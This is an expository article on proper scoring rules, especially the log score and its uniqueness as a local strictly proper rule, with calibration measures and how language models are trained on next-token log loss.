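# The log score, locality, and whether a language model's probabilities are its beliefs

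## Scoring rules, calibration and how language models are trained

The logarithmic score, or log score, grades a probability forecast. A forecaster divides 100% among the possible outcomes, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happens. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1952, two years after the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score based on squared errors. Both are still in everyday use. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) mentions that the public forecasting site Metaculus grades its users with the log score and that Good Judgement Open, another such site, uses the Brier score.

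Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also trained mostly with the log score. In the longest stage of training, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher log score. A person paid by the log score does best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. Whether a language model's probabilities are its beliefs depends on what the score rewards and on how later training changes those probabilities.

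### Proper and improper scores

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast and the outcome that occurred. Let q = (q₁, …, qₙ) be the forecaster's report over n outcomes, and S(q, i) the score when outcome i occurs. Higher scores are better throughout, and a loss is a score with its sign reversed. The literature uses both conventions, and most recent authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel, minimise losses, so it helps to check the sign before comparing formulas.

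The forecaster doesn't know which outcome will occur, so they compare reports by expected score. If the true probabilities are p = (p₁, …, pₙ), the expected score of reporting q is Σᵢ pᵢ S(q, i), which weights each possible score by its probability. A scoring rule is proper if reporting q = p gives the highest expected score for every p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. Usage varies, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.

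Only a strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to prefer honesty to every other report. A rule that scores every report zero is proper but not strictly proper, since honesty does as well as anything else but no better. A more realistic example is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Its average over many questions is accuracy. It is proper but not strictly proper, because any report that rates the same outcome most likely gets the same score.

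Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An honest forecaster reports those numbers. Another, with the same information, exaggerates and reports (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). A third claims to be certain of A. The table gives the formulas of four scoring rules and the expected score of each report.

| Score | Formula if answer i is right | Honest (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Exaggerated (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | Certain (1, 0, 0) |
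|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln qᵢ | −0.90 | −1.00 | −∞ |
| Brier | 2qᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ² | 0.46 | 0.395 | 0.20 |
| Spherical | qᵢ / √(Σⱼ qⱼ²) | 0.678 | 0.650 | 0.60 |
| Linear | qᵢ | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The log, Brier and spherical scores are strictly proper, so the honest report has the best expected score in all three rows. Under the linear score, the exaggerated report does better. It scores 0.2 more than the honest report when A is right, 0.15 less when B is right and 0.05 less when C is right. Weighted by the true probabilities, that is a gain of 0.12 against a loss of 0.05. The expected linear score is Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, which rises whenever the forecaster shifts probability from a less likely answer to the most likely one, so the best report is complete certainty. Neyman gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes in 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain. An honest report scores 0.54 on average,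 while claiming certain sun scores 0.70. This failure matters because the linear score looks like the obvious way to reward accuracy. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes it as intuitively appealing but improper.

Taking the logarithm fixes this. Under the log score, the exaggerated report gains 0.29 when A is right and loses 0.69 when either of the others is. Since A is right six times in ten, exaggerating loses about 0.10 on average.

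The Brier score has several versions. Gneiting and Raftery subtract a further 1 from the formula in the table, but adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which report is best. Papers on language models mostly use a two-outcome version, the average of (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 or 0 and lower is better. For a yes-or-no forecast that put probability q on what happened, the formula in the table equals 1 − 2(1 − q)², so the two versions always rank forecasts the same way.

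### What a misreport costs

For the log score, the expected shortfall of reporting q when the truth is p is

Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, its negative, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), is at most Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add to one. The shortfall is therefore zero only when q = p, so the log score is strictly proper. In the example, the shortfall is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln 2 + 0.1 ln 2, or about 0.105, which is the difference between the two table entries before rounding.

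Under the Brier score, someone who believes p expects to score Σᵢ pᵢ² by reporting p and 2Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ² by reporting q. The difference is Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², the squared distance between p and q, which is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065 in the example. It is positive unless q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Neyman points out that the shortfall can be read in two ways. It is the loss that a forecaster who believes p expects from lying and reporting q. It is also the average loss of a forecaster who sincerely believes q when the right probabilities are p. The two losses are equal, so you can't tell from the score whether a forecaster is lying or mistaken.

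Honest reporting gets the best expected score under both the log and Brier rules, but the two penalize departures from honesty differently. Suppose a forecaster all but rules out C and reports (0.667, 0.332, 0.001). The expected penalty is about 0.37 under the log score, three and a half times the penalty for the exaggeration, but about 0.015 under the Brier score, less than a quarter of the penalty for the exaggeration. The log penalty is large because KL divergence depends on ratios, and the reported probability of C is too low by a factor of a hundred. The Brier score uses squared distance, which depends on differences, and that probability is off by only 0.099. Real forecasters are always somewhat off, so the choice of rule can decide who wins. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data comes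 in.

There are many strictly proper scores, since every strictly convex function of the forecast yields one, by a theorem that goes back to McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage. When there are three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only one that depends solely on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score applies to a single forecast, whereas calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out true, and likewise at every other level. For a language model, the claim is usually that a given answer is right, and the probability attached to that claim is the model's confidence.

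The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and in each bin compares average confidence with the share of answers that were right. With N answers in all and |Bₘ| of them in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|.

A calibration error of zero means that the model is perfectly calibrated, as far as the bins can show. The value changes with the choice of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that authors rarely justify that choice.

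A perfectly calibrated forecast can be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but tells the town nothing it didn't know. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely over the possible outcomes. A language model can do the same by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

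The rain forecast lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidences give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model can raise all of them without changing its AUROC, as long as their order stays the same. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC for this reason, noting the degenerate case in which ECE is zero and AUROC is no better than chance.

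An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 easy questions correctly and 150 of 500 hard ones, for a total of 600 right out of 1,000. The last column gives the score for each confidence, treated as a two-outcome forecast of whether the answer is right.

| Confidence attached | ECE | AUROC | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0 | 0.50 | −0.673 |
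| 0.9 on the easy half, 0.3 on the hard half | 0 | 0.81 | −0.468 |
| 0.99 on the easy half, 0.6 on the hard half | 0.195 | 0.81 | −0.632 |

The first two rows have the same ECE, and the last two have the same AUROC. The log score separates all three and ranks the overconfident model ahead of the calibrated but useless one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination because the average of any proper score splits into three parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel label uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. Here uncertainty contributes a loss of 0.673, set by the 60% base rate. Telling the easy half from the hard half reduces the loss by 0.205, and the overconfidence in the last row adds back 0.164.

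Developers seldom publish these measures, even though calculating them takes only a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

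### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials would be about 6, 3 and 1, giving probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next token.

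The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A passage of six tokens, each at 0.9, has a probability of 0.53. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the log score of a passage is the sum of the log scores of its tokens.

During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters to raise the log score of the token that actually came next. Engineers call the negative of this score the cross-entropy loss, and statisticians know the method as maximum likelihood. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models whose data and code are public, with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model,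 which continues text and is not specifically trained to answer users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on the responses, using the same log score as in pretraining. The training text now consists of demonstrations of how an assistant should reply, rather than whatever people happened to write. Lambert describes this stage as teaching format and the basics of following instructions.

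Preference training no longer uses a single correct continuation as the target. In the standard pipeline, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model rates highly, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from a reference model to limit how far it moves from its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

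Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model writes an attempt, the checker returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that, because every prompt had an unambiguous check, the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training signal. A right answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 0.95 or 0.05.

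Most of the computing still goes into pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that base-model training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days, on a cluster that grew to 1,024 processors, while supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine days.

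## Why the log score is the only local proper rule, and whether locality is a virtue

At each position in a training text, the log score depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on how it divided the rest among the other tokens. A scoring rule is local if the score for outcome i depends on the report q only through qᵢ, so that S(q, i) = sᵢ(qᵢ) for some function sᵢ. The linear score is local but improper, while the Brier and spherical scores are strictly proper but not local. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only rule that is both local and strictly proper, up to multiplying by a positive number and adding constants.

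### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are at least three outcomes and each function sᵢ has a derivative everywhere between 0 and 1. If the rule is proper for all distributions without zero probabilities, then there are constants A ≥ 0 and B₁, …, Bₙ such that

sᵢ(x) = A ln x + Bᵢ.

The rule is strictly proper when A is positive. When A is zero, the score ignores the report altogether.

To prove this, take a forecaster whose true probabilities are p and who considers moving a tiny amount ε of probability from outcome j to outcome i. Starting from the honest report, the move raises the expected score by about ε·pᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) and lowers it by about ε·pⱼsⱼ′(pⱼ). Under a proper rule neither this move nor its reverse can help, so

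pᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) = pⱼsⱼ′(pⱼ)

for every pair of outcomes.

Let gᵢ(x) = x·sᵢ′(x). Whatever the true probabilities are, g₁(p₁), g₂(p₂) and the rest are all equal. If p₁ is fixed at 0.1, p₂ can still take any value between 0 and 0.9, because a third outcome can have the remaining probability. Since g₂(p₂) must equal g₁(0.1) for all these values, g₂ is constant between 0 and 0.9. A smaller p₁ gives a wider range that contains this one, so the constant is the same. As p₁ can be as small as we like, g₂ equals a single constant A everywhere between 0 and 1. The same argument works for every other outcome, with the same A. Hence sᵢ′(x) = A/x, and integrating gives sᵢ(x) = A ln x + Bᵢ.

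Conversely, every rule of this form with A ≥ 0 is proper. The constants Bᵢ add Σᵢ pᵢBᵢ to the expected score whatever the report, and the expected shortfall from reporting q instead of p is A times the KL divergence from p to q. If A were negative, the honest report would have the lowest expected score.

The proof also gives a quick test for any local rule, which is whether x·s′(x) is constant. For the linear score, x·s′(x) equals x, which is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the honest forecast in the earlier example, so the forecaster gains by shifting probability towards A. A score of √qᵢ distorts the forecast less but still fails, because x·s′(x) is √x/2. The best report under that score makes each probability proportional to the square of the true one, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into roughly (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

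### Why two outcomes are different

With two outcomes, the report (q, 1 − q) contains only one free number, so every scoring rule is local. The proof breaks down where it held p₁ fixed and varied p₂, because fixing one probability now fixes the other. If the rule uses the same function s for both outcomes, all that remains is

p·s′(p) = (1 − p)·s′(1 − p).

This ties the value of x·s′(x) at 0.7 to its value at 0.3, but leaves its values at 0.7 and 0.6 unrelated.

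There is a great deal of room left. Choose any positive function g with g(x) = g(1 − x), and let s′(x) = g(x)/x. When the true probability is p, the expected score changes with the report q at the rate

p·s′(q) − (1 − p)·s′(1 − q) = g(q)(p − q)/(q(1 − q)),

which is positive below p and negative above it. The honest report is therefore the unique best one. A constant g gives the log score. Taking g(x) = 2x(1 − x) gives s(x) = 2x − x², and the two-outcome Brier score is just 2s(x) − 1. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, describe a method that generates a "virtually inexhaustible number" of such rules for test questions with two possible answers.

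The local score s(x) = 2x − x² is not proper with three outcomes. If the forecaster's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), x·s′(x) takes the values 0.48, 0.42 and 0.18. Because these differ, honesty can't be optimal. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.676, but could expect 0.70 by reporting (⅔, ⅓, 0), which treats the third outcome as impossible. The three-outcome Brier score prevents this by subtracting the squares of all three probabilities, so it is not local.

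The theorem therefore gives no reason to choose the log score for yes-or-no claims, such as whether a model's answer is right. That matters for rewards based on a model's stated confidence.

The exception is easy to overlook. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, derive the log score from locality, strict propriety and a requirement they call aggregation coherence. Aggregation coherence requires that a forecast of the country where an event will happen get the same total score whether the forecaster predicts the country directly or predicts the continent and then the country within it. Their proof starts with two outcomes, reaches the equation p·s′(p) = (1 − p)·s′(1 − p), and concludes that s′(t) = c/t. That doesn't follow, because s(t) = 2t − t² also satisfies the equation, making both sides 2p(1 − p).

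Their theorem still holds, though. The proof can be repaired by running its first step with three outcomes, as above, which makes aggregation coherence unnecessary. It can also be repaired by using aggregation coherence itself, which for a local rule amounts to s(rt) = s(r) + s(t) + C for some constant C. The only continuous solutions are logarithms plus a constant, so propriety is needed only to settle the sign of the logarithm.

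### A theorem with several authors

Aczel and Ostrowski, in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*, credit the differentiable case to several works, including Good's 1952 paper. They present the problem as how to pay an expert for probability estimates so that the expert reports them honestly. They also point out that John McCarthy's 1956 paper announced the theorem, crediting the mathematician Andrew Gleason, but gave no proof and omitted the condition that there be more than two outcomes. The theorem is false without that condition, and they give 2p − p² as a counterexample.

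Shuford and his co-authors came to the problem from educational testing, where a student divides probability among the answers to a multiple-choice question. Philosophers often cite their 1966 proof, which again assumes a differentiable function. In 1971 Leonard Savage published an influential treatment of proper scoring rules as a foundation for subjective probability. Savage and McCarthy's theorem about convex functions leads to a second proof, and Waghmare and Ziegel give a short version for densities. In the discrete case, the theorem rebuilds a proper score from the expected score of an honest forecaster. Applied to a local rule, it returns

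sᵢ(pᵢ) + pᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) − Σⱼ pⱼ²sⱼ′(pⱼ).

This equals the original sᵢ(pᵢ) only if the second and third terms cancel, so pᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) must again be the same for every outcome. Statisticians now usually cite José Bernardo's 1979 paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, for the uniqueness result.

The assumption of differentiability is unnecessary. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* presents this as a new result, but Aczel and Ostrowski reported in 1973 that P. Fischer had already proved it. Alfréd Rényi had written a similar proof but not published it, and Gleason later found another independently.

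Aczel and Ostrowski's own version, for a rule that uses one function f for every outcome, runs as follows. Compare two distributions that differ only in their first two probabilities, and apply propriety twice, treating each in turn as the truth. Combining the two inequalities shows that f can never decrease. A function that never decreases has a derivative at almost every point, so there is some r where f′(r) exists. Propriety also implies that, for small δ,

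p·[f(p + δ) − f(p)]/δ ≤ r·[f(r) − f(r − δ)]/δ

whenever p + r < 1, along with similar inequalities in the other direction. As δ shrinks, these squeeze the slope of f at p until it has to equal r·f′(r)/p. One point with a derivative is therefore enough to force the logarithm everywhere.

With two outcomes, a strictly proper rule can be discontinuous. McCutcheon's example, written as a loss, is (1 − x)², where x is the probability given to the outcome that occurs, plus a penalty of 1 when x is between ⅓ and ⅔ and of 3 when x is below ⅓. The jumps don't reward dishonesty. Raising the reported probability of an event past ⅓ reduces the penalty by 2 if the event happens and increases it by 1 if it doesn't, so it lowers the expected penalty exactly when the true probability is above ⅓.

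### Looser kinds of locality

The log score's uniqueness depends on a strict definition of locality. When the outcome is a number on a continuous scale, the forecast is a density p(x), and a rule might use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome as well as its height. The Hyvärinen score does this. In one dimension, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, it is

−(ln p)″(x) − ½[(ln p)′(x)]².

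For a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, this score is 1/v − (x − μ)²/(2v²). If the outcomes have mean μ₀ and variance v₀, the average score is 1/v − [v₀ + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2v²), which is highest when μ = μ₀ and v = v₀. More generally, the score is strictly proper for densities that are smooth enough and well behaved in the tails.

Multiplying p by a constant adds a constant to ln p and does not change its derivatives. One can therefore compute the Hyvärinen score without the normalising constant, the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. In many statistical models that factor is a sum or integral too large to calculate. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that Aapo Hyvärinen proposed fitting models this way in 2005 to avoid calculating it, and that the method, score matching, has been important in recent generative modelling. They add that rules of this kind exist only when the highest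 derivative they use is of even order.

Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, extend the idea to discrete outcomes, where there are no derivatives. They assign each outcome a set of neighbours and let the score depend on the probabilities of the outcome that occurs and its neighbours. If the outcomes are whole numbers, the neighbours of 5 might be 4 and 6. Rules that use only the ratios between neighbouring probabilities can also be computed without the normalising constant.

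One of their examples is estimating how many fish live in a lake. Someone catches a fish at random, tags it and puts it back, and does this c times. The number of times a given fish is caught roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ = c/N, where N is the unknown number of fish. The observer can't count the fish that were never caught, so the distribution has to leave out zero, and its normalising constant then leaves the maximum likelihood estimate without a simple formula. The constant cancels in the ratio of the probability of x + 1 catches to the probability of x catches, which is θ/(x + 1). A rule based on these ratios gives the estimate θ = (c − f₁)/n, where n is the number of different fish caught and f₁ is the number caught exactly once. With 100 catches of 80 different fish, 64 of them caught once, the estimate of θ is 0.45, which implies about 222 fish. Solving numerically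 for the maximum likelihood estimate gives about 215.

The log score can't be computed without normalising the probabilities. In a language model, softmax does the normalising, so the other tokens' logits affect the score only through the sum that softmax divides by.

### The case for locality

Suppose answer 1 is right and two forecasters reported (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both get −0.51 on the log score, but their Brier scores are 0.74 and 0.76, so the second forecaster scores higher for spreading the remaining 40% evenly over the two wrong answers. It is hard to say what the second forecaster got right that the first didn't.

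The Brier score can even rank a forecast above one that gave the right answer more probability. If answer 1 is right, (0.6, 0.4, 0) scores 0.68 and (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) scores 0.70. The reversal can be extreme when there are many outcomes. In an election with 101 candidates, one forecaster might give the eventual winner 10% and a rival 90%, while another gives the winner 0% and each of the other hundred candidates 1%. Their Brier scores are −0.62 and −0.01, so the forecaster who ruled out the winner scores much higher. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a rule implausible if such reversals can occur however large the ratio between the two probabilities given to the right answer, and shows that several widely used non-local rules have this defect.

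These results look less strange if we split the Brier score into two parts. The score is twice the linear score minus a penalty, Σⱼ qⱼ², which is larger for more concentrated forecasts and doesn't depend on the outcome. The penalty cancels the linear score's incentive to exaggerate. It is exactly the right size on average, but on a single question it can outweigh the credit for the right answer.

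McCutcheon gives an example of the unfairness that can result. Someone tosses a coin that may be biased and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die that may also be biased. The three outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice reports (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy gives the die a one-third chance of landing six and Beatrice gives it a half. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Under the Brier score, Beatrice still beats Amy by 0.865 to 0.86, and Amy can fairly complain that she lost because of her opinion about the die.

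Suppose the coin does land heads 70% of the time and the die is fair, so the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). Amy's forecast is then better, and her Brier score is higher by 0.015 on average. Yet Beatrice gets the higher Brier score whenever the coin lands heads or the die lands six, which happens 75% of the time. Under the log score, they tie on heads, Amy wins 25% of the time and Beatrice wins 5%. The example shows that a non-local score can mislead in a small sample for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It doesn't show that the Brier score encourages dishonesty, because Amy scores higher in the long run under both rules.

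The philosopher J. M. Joyce argues that if two different forecasts are equally accurate, the forecast halfway between them should be more accurate than either. This principle supports the Brier score here. Beatrice's report is halfway between (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so it should be more accurate than both. Joyce reasons that we wouldn't advise someone to take a pill that randomly nudges their beliefs, since it is as likely to move them away from the truth as towards it. McCutcheon accepts this when there are two outcomes, but replies that a pill doesn't move anyone away from the truth if it changes only the probabilities of the false outcomes.

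McCutcheon also appeals to Bayes' theorem. An outcome supports one probabilistic hypothesis over another in proportion to the probabilities they assigned it, so two hypotheses that both assigned it 60% gain equal support. If accuracy should match evidential support, the scoring rule must be local. This argument is less decisive than the one about the die, because someone who prefers the Brier score can deny that the two have to match. McCutcheon quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1998 acknowledged the log score's connection with maximum likelihood and still found the score "not really recommendable".

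A more practical argument for locality concerns forecasts with many parts. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results. A forecaster can get a log score for the whole tournament by giving probabilities for each match as it comes up and adding the 63 log scores. The Brier score for the whole tournament requires the probabilities of all 2⁶³ sets of results.

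Adding up Brier scores match by match is a different rule from scoring all the matches as a single forecast, and it can produce a different winner. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of ½ in New York and ½ in Tokyo, and another gives ⅓ and ⅘. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding the squared errors for the two cities gives 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.48 for the second, so the second wins. Scoring the four combinations of weather as a single forecast gives errors of 0.75 and 0.84, so the first wins. Under the log score, the second forecaster wins either way, because they gave rain in both cities a probability of 0.27 and the first gave it 0.25.

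A passage of text has the same structure as the tournament, with each token corresponding to a match, but it has far more possible results. Developers who fine-tune with a loss other than the log score can no longer count on token-by-token scores agreeing with a score for the whole passage.

Du adds that differences in log score are easy to interpret. With logarithms to base 2, a lead of one bit means that a forecaster typically gave the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival did. A difference in Brier score can't be interpreted this way, because it depends partly on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't occur. Differences in log score also stay the same when forecasts are converted from one variable to another. For example, wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a density for speed determines a density for power. The conversion multiplies every forecaster's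 density at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one subtracts their log scores. Du gives a case in which another common rule reverses its ranking of two forecasts when they are converted from wind speed to wind power.

### Selten's objections

The log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives an outcome zero probability gets minus infinity if it happens, and no later score can offset it. Shuford and his co-authors saw this as a practical obstacle and asked how anyone could give a student such a score. Selten complained that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that is merely extremely improbable.

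With three or more outcomes, any local and strictly proper score must fall without limit as x, the probability reported for the actual outcome, approaches zero, because the theorem leaves only A ln x + Bᵢ. A bounded rule therefore can't have both properties. The Brier score isn't local, and the linear score isn't proper. Bounding the log score by setting a minimum probability makes it improper too. Suppose an examiner treats every probability below 1% as if it were 1%. A student who thinks answer C has a 0.5% chance then does best to report zero for C and add the 0.5% to the other answers.

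McCutcheon thinks the infinite penalty is deserved, because someone who gave an event zero probability would accept any bet against it, at any odds, and go on losing. Penalties for nonzero probabilities are manageable. If an outcome given a probability of one in a trillion occurs, the forecaster loses about 40 bits. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle a language model's token probabilities never receive an infinite penalty, but a model that writes "100%" in an answer can receive one if it is wrong.

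Selten also complains that the log score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. There is often no good reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice could decide which of two theories scores better. McCutcheon replies with a coin toss that has a third outcome, "other", for landing on its edge or flying off into space. If the true probability of "other" is 10⁻⁵ and a forecaster says 10⁻¹⁰, the error lowers the average score by only about 0.0001 per toss, because the large penalty hardly ever applies. Even saying 10⁻⁵⁰ lowers it by only about 0.001.

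This is right about averages, but Selten was worried about particular comparisons. Suppose a forecaster leads a rival by 0.01 per question after 1,000 questions, a total lead of 10. If an event then occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the rival gave 10⁻⁵, the forecaster loses 11.5 relative to the rival, which wipes out the lead. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ per question, such an event has about a 1% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 questions. So the danger is small when extreme probabilities are roughly right, but considerable when a forecaster assigns tiny probabilities carelessly. Anyone who reports an average log score would do well to check how much of it comes from the few worst questions.

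Selten also wanted a scoring rule to be neutral between two theories. The expected loss from reporting q when p is true should equal the expected loss from reporting p when q is true. The Brier score satisfies this because its expected loss is a squared distance. The log score doesn't, because its expected loss is the KL divergence, which changes when p and q are swapped. The expected loss is 0.131 for reporting ½ when the truth is ¼, and 0.144 for reporting ¼ when the truth is ½.

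McCutcheon replies that the Brier score stops being neutral between the two mistakes when the forecasts cover more than one event. Suppose one forecaster makes the first of these mistakes about event A, and another makes the second mistake about an independent event B. Their expected Brier losses are equal. Now ask each of them for a forecast of both events together, and suppose each is exactly right about the other event and about the events' independence. Over the four combinations of A and B, their expected Brier losses are 0.0625 and 0.078, although neither forecaster has made a new mistake. Under the log score, their expected losses stay at 0.131 and 0.144.

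### Near misses

Locality is a drawback when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Suppose one forecaster gives a football team a 10% chance of scoring three goals and a 90% chance of scoring four, while another gives 10% to three and 90% to nine. If the team scores three, the two forecasters tie on the log score, but most people would rather have had the first forecast.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use widely, gives the two football forecasts different losses, 0.81 and 4.86. The loss is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second makes the rule proper by allowing for the forecast's own spread. Waghmare and Ziegel give this sensitivity to distance as one reason for the rule's popularity,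 and contrast it with the harsh penalties of the log score, which don't depend on how close the rest of the forecast was to the outcome.

Du disputes that the CRPS rewards near misses. A forecast scores best when the outcome is its median, even if it gave the median no probability. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to two goals and 50% to four, and another gives 50% to three and 50% to six. If the team scores three, the CRPS losses are 0.50 and 0.75, so the forecaster who ruled out three goals beats the one who gave it an even chance. Du constructs a similar case from two densities of identical shape, each with two peaks. The claim that the rule is sensitive to distance goes back to a proof by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, and Du points out that the proof relies on a restrictive definition of when one forecast is further from the truth than another.

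A defender of the CRPS could accept the football result. Someone who is preparing for the number of goals, and loses something for every goal the forecast is off by, may well be better off with a forecast that is always one goal off than with one that is exact half the time and three goals off the other half. The choice of score depends on whether being close has any value to the person using the forecast. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules*, note that every statistical decision problem yields its own proper scoring rule, so a user who knows the loss from each kind of error can build a score from those losses.

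How much each error matters is harder to specify for text. The log score gives a model no credit for expecting "couch" when the next word is "sofa", and a rule that did give credit would need a measure of distance between every pair of tokens that changes with the context. Even for numerical forecasts, where distances are easy to define, Du recommends always reporting the log score alongside any other rule an evaluator chooses.

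## What next-token training rewards

A document's log score is the sum of its tokens' log scores, so a model that predicts each next token well also gives good probabilities to whole documents. The Brier and spherical scores don't add up this way, although developers can still apply them to each token.

### From tokens to texts

Let q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) be the probability a model gives to token t after seeing the tokens before it. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the log score of a text x with T tokens follows a chain rule:

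ln q(x) = Σₜ ln q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The rule holds for any text and any model, however bad its predictions. A special end-of-text token, which the model predicts like any other, accounts for texts of different lengths.

Suppose every text in a tiny language is a two-word weather report, with "heavy" or "light" followed by "rain" or "snow". A model gives "heavy" and "light" 0.5 each. It gives "rain" 0.8 after "heavy" and 0.4 after "light". The probability of "heavy rain" is then 0.4, "heavy snow" 0.1, "light rain" 0.2 and "light snow" 0.3. If the actual report is "heavy rain", the log scores of its two tokens are −0.693 and −0.223. They add up to −0.916, which is ln 0.4.

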